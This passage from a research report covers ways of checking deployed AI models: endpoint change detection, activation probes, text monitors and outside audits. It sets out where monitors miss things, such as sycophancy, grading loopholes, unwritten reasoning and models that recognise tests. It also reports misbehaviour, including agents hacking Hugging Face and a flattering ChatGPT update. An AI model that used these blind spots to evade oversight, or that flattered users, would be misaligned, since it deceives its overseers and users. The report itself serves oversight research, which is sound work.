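| **Log-probability tracking** | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| **Algebra questions** | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| **Model Equality Testing** | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the difference in accuracy between them could be due to chance, but log-probability tracking is more than 2,000 times cheaper. It is also better at finding small changes. When the researchers deleted weights, log-probability tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 with one weight in 1,024 missing. The algebra questions reached that score with one in 16 missing, and Model Equality Testing with half missing. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a cheaper form of further training that alters the weights much less.

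The yearly prices cover one response to each prompt per hour, but the AUCs come from tests with ten responses on each side. To get the measured accuracy, a user would have to wait ten hours for enough responses or send ten requests an hour, which would cost about $1.40 a year. The other two methods need the same adjustment, so log-probability tracking is still the cheapest.

### 189 endpoints, checked every hour

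Chauvin and colleagues also ran their check every hour for over four months on 189 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model served by one provider). Some endpoints were available for only part of that time, so the total was 42.8 endpoint-years, or about 375,000 hourly tests. A 1% false-alarm rate would have produced about 3,750 false alarms, so the researchers set a strict threshold. They compared each set of 24 hourly responses with the previous 24 and flagged a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

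The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Even if every one was a false alarm, the false-alarm rate would be about one in 10,000 tests. The sensitivity is unknown because nobody outside the providers knew when the models had really changed. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

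The method works only if the API returns log-probabilities. Of the 710 endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, 164 (23%) returned them. Providers can also make such checks more expensive. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output per request to its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter. That would raise the price of one request an hour to only about $1.70 a year.

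### Checks that need only the answers

Most endpoints return only text, and a single word of output is usually little help in detecting a small change to the model. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found prompts for which one word is highly informative. Their method uses the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses among likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should always get the same answer, except for border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie as most likely. In theory, exact ties should almost never happen, but they occur in practice because computers round numbers. Small fluctuations between requests then determine which of the tied tokens the model picks.

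A tie makes the answer extremely sensitive to changes in the model. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, and an update raises one of the scores by δ. At temperature τ, that token's probability becomes

1/(1 + e^(−δ/τ)).

If δ is 0.01 and τ is 1, the probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take a huge number of answers to detect. If τ is 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so the answers stop varying and a handful is enough to detect the change. On an ordinary prompt, where one answer is clearly the most likely, the same update would have no visible effect at low temperature because the model would give that answer every time, before and after the update.

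The check, called border-input tracking, sends short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature. It keeps the prompts that produce more than one answer, called border inputs, and collects 50 reference responses to each. Later it collects three new responses to each of five border inputs and compares them with the reference responses. One prompt would not be enough, because even if the model has not changed, a two-way tie gives the same token three times in a row 25% of the time. If the prompts are independent, the chance that this happens on all five is about one in a thousand.

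Border-input tracking had an AUC of 0.9 on altered versions of nine open models, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. At that price, the best alternative that used only the model's answers reached 0.61. Border-input tracking still had an AUC of 0.87 when the only change to a model was a single step of further training. In a survey of 131 commercial endpoints, the researchers found border inputs for up to 78%, compared with the 23% that returned log-probabilities in the earlier survey.

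In an earlier run, Chauvin and colleagues tested 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight changes that lasted at least four days, a minimum they set to rule out brief fluctuations. One of the eight matched an entry in a public changelog. On January 29, the provider Together AI had started redirecting requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Each test takes only a few requests, but an operator who used the same four-day minimum would detect a change at least four days after it happened.

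Behavioural fingerprints use more requests but do not need special prompts for each endpoint. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts, typically every few hours. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content, and measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from a baseline. A permutation test gives a p-value for each new fingerprint. The system then combines the evidence from successive fingerprints with e-values, the bets described earlier, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

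Leshin and colleagues tested five kinds of change on a model they ran themselves, fingerprinting it every hour. The next fingerprint detected a switch to another model family, a version upgrade, a change of serving software and a change to lower-precision weights. Detecting a small reduction in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 fingerprints, or 18 hours. At one fingerprint every four hours, it would have taken three days. A single fingerprint was not sensitive enough to detect this change, but repeated fingerprints were, as the delay formula predicts when misses are not all repeats of the same failure. The researchers do not report a long run on an unchanged model, which would be needed to estimate the false-alarm rate.

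### A change need not be a fault

All three methods detect changes in a model's answers, and many changes are harmless. In December 2025 the fingerprint system raised an alarm about an endpoint run by the provider Parasail. The company confirmed that it had switched to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. Log-probability tracking found 37 changes, but one was probably only a change in how the software labels tokens, because the probabilities stayed the same. Some endpoints are never stable. In November 2025 nearly every fingerprint of the model Kimi K2 triggered an alarm when the provider DeepInfra served it, while none did when its developer, Moonshot, served it.

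For these checks, investigating alarms costs far more than running the tests. At the worked example's price of $5,000 per investigation, investigating 0.86 alarms a year would cost about $4,300, roughly 30,000 times as much as the hourly requests. A provider could avoid most of this cost by checking each alarm against its update records. Customers don't have those records, so they would have to test whether the model still works for their purposes.

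Fixed prompts also miss faults that predate the baseline, new jailbreaks of an unchanged model, and faults in parts of the system that the prompts never reach. For example, sending "x" to the underlying model every hour would not have revealed the Claude Code bug, which affected only sessions that a user had left idle.

### Probes that read a model's activations

A monitor has to examine live traffic to find harm in individual conversations. A text monitor is a second language model that reads what the user and the deployed model write. A probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the deployed model's activations, which are the numbers that model computes internally while processing each token. The deployed model has to compute these anyway, so a probe adds little work and can score every token as it appears.

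Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built the Iris Cyber Probe to detect people using Beam, a Reflection AI model, for harmful hacking. For each token, the probe condenses 5,120 activations from one layer of the model into 64 features. It uses these to update a running memory of the conversation, from which it calculates a harm score between 0 and 1. The probe has about 350,000 adjustable numbers, whereas large language models have hundreds of billions.

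The training data came from about 52,000 conversations between users and AI agents. A language model split them into more than a million chunks, each containing a distinct request, action or explanation, and labelled each chunk as harmful or harmless. The researchers compared the probe with several text monitors, including one based on the model Kimi K3. For each monitor, they chose thresholds that flagged at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a validation set, and measured its performance on other data.

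| | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful chunks detected** | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| **Harmless chunks flagged** | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| **Harmful conversations detected** | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| **Harmless conversations flagged** | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| **Harmful single requests detected** | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| **Harmless single requests flagged** | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| **Harmless coding sessions flagged** | 0.56% | 0.03% |

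The probe's main advantage over the text monitor is in locating harm within a conversation, which matters if an operator wants to interrupt the model at the right moment. The two are almost equally good at identifying which conversations to review. Part of the probe's lead comes from training on labels produced by the same process as the test labels, whereas the text monitor had only written instructions. That process also left out chunks that the labelling model could not clearly classify, so the test probably contains fewer borderline cases than real traffic.

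The probe flagged 10.8% of the chunks labeled harmless, but its true false-alarm rate may be lower. It flagged 21% of these chunks in harmful conversations and 0.8% in wholly harmless ones. When the researchers read some of the flagged chunks from harmful conversations, many seemed to be harmful.

The probe often detected harm late. Across the test's 2,828 harmful conversations, its first alarm came during the first harmful chunk in 56%, before it in 10% and after it in 28%. The probe raised no alarm in the other 6%. A late alarm can still help an operator ban an account, but it may not prevent the first harmful act.

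The probe was also less accurate on conversations from real deployments than on conversations the researchers generated. It detected 92.5% of harmful deployment conversations and flagged 6.9% of harmless ones, compared with 97.8% and 2.5% for the generated conversations. With a stricter threshold, meant to flag 1% of harmless conversations, it detected 72.7% of the harmful deployment conversations and 92.1% of the harmful generated ones. Benchmarks made entirely of generated conversations may therefore make monitors look better than they are.

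### False alarms and running costs

If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, the probe's results on the main test set imply that about 1.7% of its alarms would be real. At the stricter threshold, it detects 80.2% of harmful conversations and flags 0.98% of harmless ones, so about 8% of alarms would be real. On ordinary coding sessions, where the probe flagged only 0.56%, the share would be about 14% if it detected harm as well there as on the main test set. Most alarms would be false in all three cases, so companies commonly use a probe to choose which conversations a stronger monitor should read.

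The probe's effect on speed depends on whether it has its own graphics processor (GPU). Alfano and colleagues ran Beam on four GPUs with 64 simultaneous users. Adding a fifth GPU just for the probe reduced the text produced per second by 0.6%, but output per GPU fell by about a fifth because five GPUs were producing slightly less than four had before. Running the probe on one of the original four reduced total output by 4.8%, a smaller loss per GPU, but users waited longer for the first token (385 milliseconds instead of 288).

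Text monitors can need much more computing power, because a monitor that checks every step may have to reread the conversation each time. The average test conversation had about 41,000 tokens and 19 labelled chunks, so a monitor that reread everything so far at each chunk would process about 400,000 tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost about $0.40 per conversation, although servers can reduce the cost by storing and reusing earlier work. Running the monitor once, at the end of each conversation, would cost about $0.04, but the result would come too late to stop anything.

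### How often text monitors miss misbehaviour

A text monitor's accuracy depends heavily on the model behind it. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as monitors on 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, each paired with a harmless response to the same task. The share of misbehaviour that a monitor missed ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between the two rates was −0.54). Most of the 22 were inexpensive models from 2025 or earlier, so the best current models may do better.

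The monitors were best at catching open violations of safety rules, such as helping with a harmful request. They often missed sycophancy, in which a model changes a correct answer to agree with the user's hint. Asking the monitors to quote evidence for their verdicts made them miss fewer safety violations but greatly increased false alarms. It helped little with sycophancy, perhaps because often no single sentence proves it.

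Yang and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to be a better monitor. Training it on examples of insecure code reduced its miss rate for that problem from 59% to zero, but the same monitor missed 86% of cases in which code exploited loopholes in how it would be graded. Training on the full set of examples did not solve this. The monitor then missed 70% of loophole-seeking of a kind absent from the training data, compared with 49% before any training. A monitor can therefore catch nearly all the faults its developers had in mind and still miss many others.

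These miss rates cannot simply go into the delay formula as 1 − *s*, because a monitor that misses sycophancy in one conversation may miss the same pattern in the next thousand. A single miss rate averages together faults that the monitor sometimes misses and faults that it always misses. To tell them apart, researchers would have to test whether the monitor eventually catches each fault over many different conversations.

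### Catching harm at the right moment

For AI agents, the timing of an alarm also matters. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) studies two ways an agent can come to do harm. A user may split a harmful project into steps that look innocent on their own, or an outsider may plant instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. The benchmark has about 6,200 conversations. In the harmful ones, labels mark the window from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until it carries out the overall goal. The table shows how often four monitors based on the model Gemma 4 raised any alarm, and how often the first alarm fell inside the window. Each monitor could flag at most 10% of harmless conversations.

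| What the monitor reads and judges | Divided project: any alarm | Divided project: alarm in window | Planted instructions: any alarm | Planted instructions: alarm in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The agent's latest message only** | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| **Whole conversation, judging the requests together** | 96% | 17% | Could not meet the 10% limit | Could not meet the 10% limit |
| **Whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action** | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
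| **Quotes picked out from the conversation** | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

The monitor that judged the requests together did very well on divided projects but was no better than guessing on planted instructions, with an AUC of 0.52. This problem almost disappeared when the monitor's own instructions were changed so that it judged the agent's actions. An operator who had tested the original monitor only on divided projects would have missed the problem.

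On divided projects, most alarms outside the window came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early alarm is welcome if it prompts somebody to look at the conversation, but if it stops the agent automatically, it will also interrupt work that might have turned out to be harmless.

Monitors also wrongly flagged refusals. Pramod and colleagues created versions of the harmful conversations in which the agent refused at the point where it would otherwise have committed to harm. Most of the models that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these, far above the 10% limit. In real use, reviewers would waste time on cases where the agent's training had already worked. One language model wrote all the agents' behaviour in the benchmark, so the exact percentages may differ for other agents.

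### When the reasoning is not written down

Text monitors depend on the model putting relevant information into words. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can reveal a plan that isn't visible in the final answer. Anthropic's interpretability team expects this evidence to become less useful because more capable models can do more of their thinking internally (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

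A model's activations may contain information that the model does not write down. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models exploit flaws in how a task is scored, and describes probes that detect it in real time. Such a probe still needs examples of the behaviour it is meant to find.

Another approach translates a model's activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and a second to reconstruct the activation from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have preserved much of the information. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test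 but its output did not mention this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but according to Lindsey, they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. OpenAI does not rely on activations alone either. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for internal traffic in which probes are the lowest layer, below a model-based reviewer, two levels of automated investigation and a human response.

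### Costs and blind spots compared

The table gives measured prices where they exist. The fingerprint figure assumes one fingerprint every four hours, with ten input tokens and five output tokens per request, at the same token prices as the other fixed-prompt checks. The text monitor figure assumes $1 per million tokens.

| Check | Cost | Turnaround | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
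| **Log-probability tracking** | $0.14 a year for one request an hour | Up to about a day in the field run | Probabilities of the first token after one fixed prompt | Faults present at the baseline, changes that leave the first token alone, and endpoints that hide log-probabilities |
| **Border-input tracking** | $2.20 a year for hourly tests | At least four days in the field run, to confirm that a change lasts | First word of the answers to about five prompts | Faults present at the baseline, and the 22% or more of endpoints without known border inputs |
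| **Behavioural fingerprints** | About $160 a year | Usually the next fingerprint, but 18 fingerprints for a small temperature change | Short answers to a fixed set of prompts | Faults present at the baseline, and behaviour that the prompts do not elicit |
| **Activation probe** | 4.8% less output on shared hardware, or 0.6% less with an extra GPU | During the response, though often after the first harmful step | Internal activations for every token | Kinds of harm absent from its training, and models whose activations the operator cannot read |
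| **Text monitor** | About $0.40 per long conversation if it rereads at every step, or $0.04 if it reads once | After each step, or at the end of the conversation | Everything that the user, the model and its tools write | Reasoning that the model does not write down, many cases of sycophancy, and misbehaviour that its instructions do not cover |

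## What do thorough audits add, and how often are they done?

Running a cheap check more often does not reveal the kinds of faults it cannot detect. To find those, an operator needs people who can decide what to look for as they go. The worked example assumed that such an audit costs $50,000 and takes 14 days. Audits published in 2026 suggest that a deep one costs several times as much and takes much longer.

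### What auditors can do that monitors cannot

An auditor can form a hypothesis about what might be wrong, test it, and use the result to choose the next test. In November 2026 four outside groups agreed to work inside OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Apollo Research, studies whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims that Apollo will examine: that training did not encourage models to subvert their controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. The claims depend on each other. For example, a clean record in internal use is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed an attempt.

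Auditors can also put a model in situations that ordinary users rarely create. In a 2025 statement quoted by VentureBeat, Anthropic described long tests in simulated high-stakes settings, which it said would probably catch behaviour that ordinary pre-release testing would miss. It added that there are too many ways to design these scenarios for any one team to explore them all. If one team finds no problems, that is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem.

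Some evidence exists only inside the company. OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo selected training data, saved copies of models from different stages of training, records of changes made during training, and examples of behaviour that its monitors flagged. A text monitor might detect that a model cheats on tasks, but someone with the training records could find out whether the model was rewarded for it.

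Auditors can also test the monitors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks inside OpenAI with another research group, Redwood Research, and found weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which is mainly about a different audit, notes that OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its live systems, though METR has not verified this.

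### A nine-week review

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to distinguish between strong models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

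According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the audit began on March 6, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a confidential supplement with the survey questions, an internal review of the report, and some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research. The team could also ask Anthropic's staff questions in a shared chat channel. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25, a draft on April 14, and the finished review on April 27. METR published the review on May 8, nine weeks after the audit began.

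The survey was weak evidence. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "less than 50%", so someone who saw a 1% chance and someone who saw a 45% chance would have given the same answer. Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the employees, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

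METR also objected to the argument itself, because ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger. AI that carried out all the experiments could speed up progress dramatically even if people still chose the direction of research.

METR (2026) still agreed that the risk was very low, but it probably would have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It was reassured partly by its own tests of the model and partly by the model's ordinary use, since nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field of research. The audit found faults in the safety argument but no new fault in the model.

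METR's earlier review of the risk that the same model would sabotage people's work was quicker. METR (2026) published it on March 12, about a month after Anthropic's report of February 11. METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but doubted that Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough to misaligned behaviour, partly because the model might recognise that it was being tested. The tests had missed some minor misbehaviour, so METR thought similar behaviour might remain undetected. METR would also have been less confident without several weeks of public use that had produced no major incident.

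### An eleven-week investigation

METR had more access for its next large project at Anthropic, a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but was allowed to use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

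METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, gave a main estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index that combines many test results, the ratio was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but it was very unsure of this figure. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

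The private evidence mattered because Anthropic's public wording was more definite than its internal assessment, and no test of the released models could have revealed how uncertain the company was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August 2026 Risk Report. The public version put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. One of its leading indicators implied 1.97, by METR's calculation.

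The factor of two matters for Anthropic's safety rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's concern became public 113 days after July 15.

### What an audit costs and how long it takes

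METR investigated a more urgent question in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Redwood Research's 2026 report of the same title gives the period investigated as June 26 to July 13. The results appeared on August 26, 44 days after that period ended.

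Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to work at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December, with a fuller assessment planned for early 2027.

| Audit | Staff | Length of the work | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
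| **METR, automated research at Anthropic (spring)** | A small team | 52 days | 63 days after the start |
| **METR, acceleration at Anthropic (autumn)** | About 2.5 full-time | 78 days | 85 days after the start |
| **METR and Redwood, Hugging Face incident** | 3 | 6 days on site | 44 days after the last events covered |
| **Apollo, pilot at OpenAI** | 6 | 4 months | Two reports planned |
| **Transluce, pilot at OpenAI** | Number not announced | 6 weeks | One report planned |

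None of these audits has a published price, and METR and Transluce did not charge for their work at the two companies' offices, so the cost has to be estimated from staff time. The autumn investigation took two and a half people 11 weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. Assuming a specialist costs $400,000 a year including overheads, that is about $215,000 in labour. At that rate, the six days at OpenAI cost about $28,000, excluding writing up the results, and Apollo's pilot will cost about $800,000 if all six people work full-time. These figures leave out computing power and the time of the developer's own employees.

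An audit's turnaround time depends on who has to act on its findings. In the spring review, Anthropic had METR's main objections after 19 days, but the public waited 63 days. A developer can often start fixing a problem long before the report is published, while customers and regulators may have to wait for it.

The delay has a large effect in the worked example. An audit that cost $215,000 and took 85 days would be best repeated every 42 days, which would require overlapping teams. The total cost would be about $10.5 million a year, including $6.8 million of harm done during turnaround, compared with $2.9 million for the original audit at its best interval. If the developer could act on preliminary findings after 19 days, the total would fall by half. These figures are for ordinary faults that do $20,000 of harm a day. METR was looking for evidence of catastrophic risk, and finding it once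 might justify many expensive audits.

An audit's sensitivity is harder to estimate than its cost because nobody knows how many faults the auditors missed. The 0.95 figure in the worked example is still a guess.

### The case for outside auditors with deep access

Supporters of embedded evaluation want outside auditors to work within a company with access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late and too narrow. Some of the most serious risks arise while the company is using a model internally, where the model could, for example, tamper with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to alarms. An outside team that receives only the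 finished model cannot examine the company's internal use or its procedures. Apollo points out that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

Another argument is that companies cannot publish everything needed to check their claims. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) notes that publishing some safety information would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. An evaluator can read that information in confidence and publish a reasoned conclusion. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Someone who doesn't work for the developer has less reason to accept a convenient reading of ambiguous evidence, such as treating a missing survey answer as a reassuring one.

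Full independence has been difficult to achieve, partly because of funding. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it.

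Developers also have some control over what auditors publish. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's spring review and a lighter one in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic blocked neither review and removed nothing from either. It had no veto over the autumn investigation, but it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other AI developers. METR could disclose the removal, but readers cannot check its main conclusion.

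Restrictions on access matter more for finding faults, because auditors cannot examine what the developer withholds. Partway through the autumn investigation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish those results. The full report will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

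Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports concerns that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Mowshowitz criticises OpenAI for falling short of Altman's promise but still welcomes the pilots, because OpenAI allowed them voluntarily. Apollo and Transluce can report which restrictions affected their conclusions.

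### Calendar and event triggers

A calendar trigger starts an audit after a fixed time, such as a year, while an event trigger starts one after an event such as a release, an incident or a jump in a model's capability. Calendar triggers are easy to enforce and do not depend on anyone noticing a problem. Event triggers prompt audits when the risk has probably changed, but they fail if nobody notices the event or the developer has an incentive to define it narrowly.

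From 2028, an Illinois law will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement signed in September 2026, as a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. That deadline doesn't determine how often the auditors will conduct audits.

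The European Union combines the two kinds of trigger. Its AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, but sets no interval. The accompanying voluntary Code of Practice asks companies to assess a model before release and to update their report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself. These provisions mostly concern providers' own assessments, which need not be as independent as an outside audit.

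Developers' early safety frameworks tied evaluations to growth in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in efficiency. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase and every three months of further training. Anthropic's 2024 policy set the threshold at a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements. All three companies have since revised these documents. Compute is easy to measure during a large training run, but a trigger based on it can miss a jump in capability that comes from better tools or a new way of using the same model.

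Outside testing has mostly been tied to model releases. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, dated July 9, 2026, that compared it with recent models and with its pre-release versions. Incidents can also prompt an investigation, as happened at Hugging Face. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent root-cause investigations when AI agents misbehave.

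A resident team does not have to wait for either kind of trigger, and it can follow up a suspicion without first negotiating access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* notes that it can still require some redactions. At $400,000 each, six full-time evaluators would cost $2.4 million a year, 12 times the whole monitoring budget in the worked example. OpenAI's arrangements with Apollo and Transluce are closer to conventional audits, because each has a fixed length and scope.

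### An annual audit and the pace of releases

New models now appear much more often than once a year. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* discusses. GPT-5.6 Sol followed in July, GPT-6 Astra by September and GPT-6.2 Astra by November. At this average rate of one release every two to three months, an annual audit could examine only about one in five new models while that model was the newest.

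Even a nine-week review may not cover a company's most capable model by the time it is finished. When METR finished its spring review of the risks from Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. The review's conclusions were still accurate for Opus 4.6 but did not apply to the newer model.

By the delay formula, an annual audit with a sensitivity of 0.95 and an 85-day turnaround would take an average of 287 days to report a fault. At the 2026 pace, OpenAI would release about four more models in that time. The result would still be useful if the newer models had the same fault, for example because they shared training data, or if the fault lay in the company's procedures. An audit of how staff respond to alarms may stay relevant through several releases, even if an audit of a model's capabilities is out of date before the next one.

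Auditing every release would solve part of this problem. At five releases a year, audits as large as METR's autumn investigation would cost about $1.1 million in labour and would often overlap, because each takes longer than the gap between releases. Six-day investigations would be much cheaper but cover less. Release audits would also miss faults that begin between releases and come too late to prevent harm a model did inside the company before its release.

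## How long have faults in deployed models gone undetected?

Developers have published detailed accounts of several faults in deployed models, mostly after users complained. The faults lasted from a few hours to more than five months. Each fault's duration has up to three parts: the time before any sign of trouble appeared, the time the developer took to believe the signs, and the time the repair took.

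### A sycophantic update to ChatGPT

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had recognized the problem by Sunday, April 27, from two days of usage data and user feedback. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a five-day fault could reach many of them.

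Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's evaluations on fixed datasets, and a small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy, and the safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Some of the experts who talked with the model said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the test users had responded well.

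More frequent A/B tests would probably have made OpenAI more confident in its wrong decision to release the update. The update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B tests counted the same ratings, so they were poorly suited to showing that the model had become too agreeable. An evaluation for sycophancy would have helped most, because it could have stopped the release.

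### Three bugs behind one wave of complaints

In August and September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's servers lowered the quality of Claude's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the first to August 5, when the system began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer conversations. At first, this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic divided work among its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Those users' later messages tended to go to the same servers, so some users were affected much more than others.

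On September 4, Anthropic deployed a fix for a bug that had begun 30 days earlier. Users started to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late August. When complaints jumped on August 29, it did not immediately connect the increase with a server change made that day.

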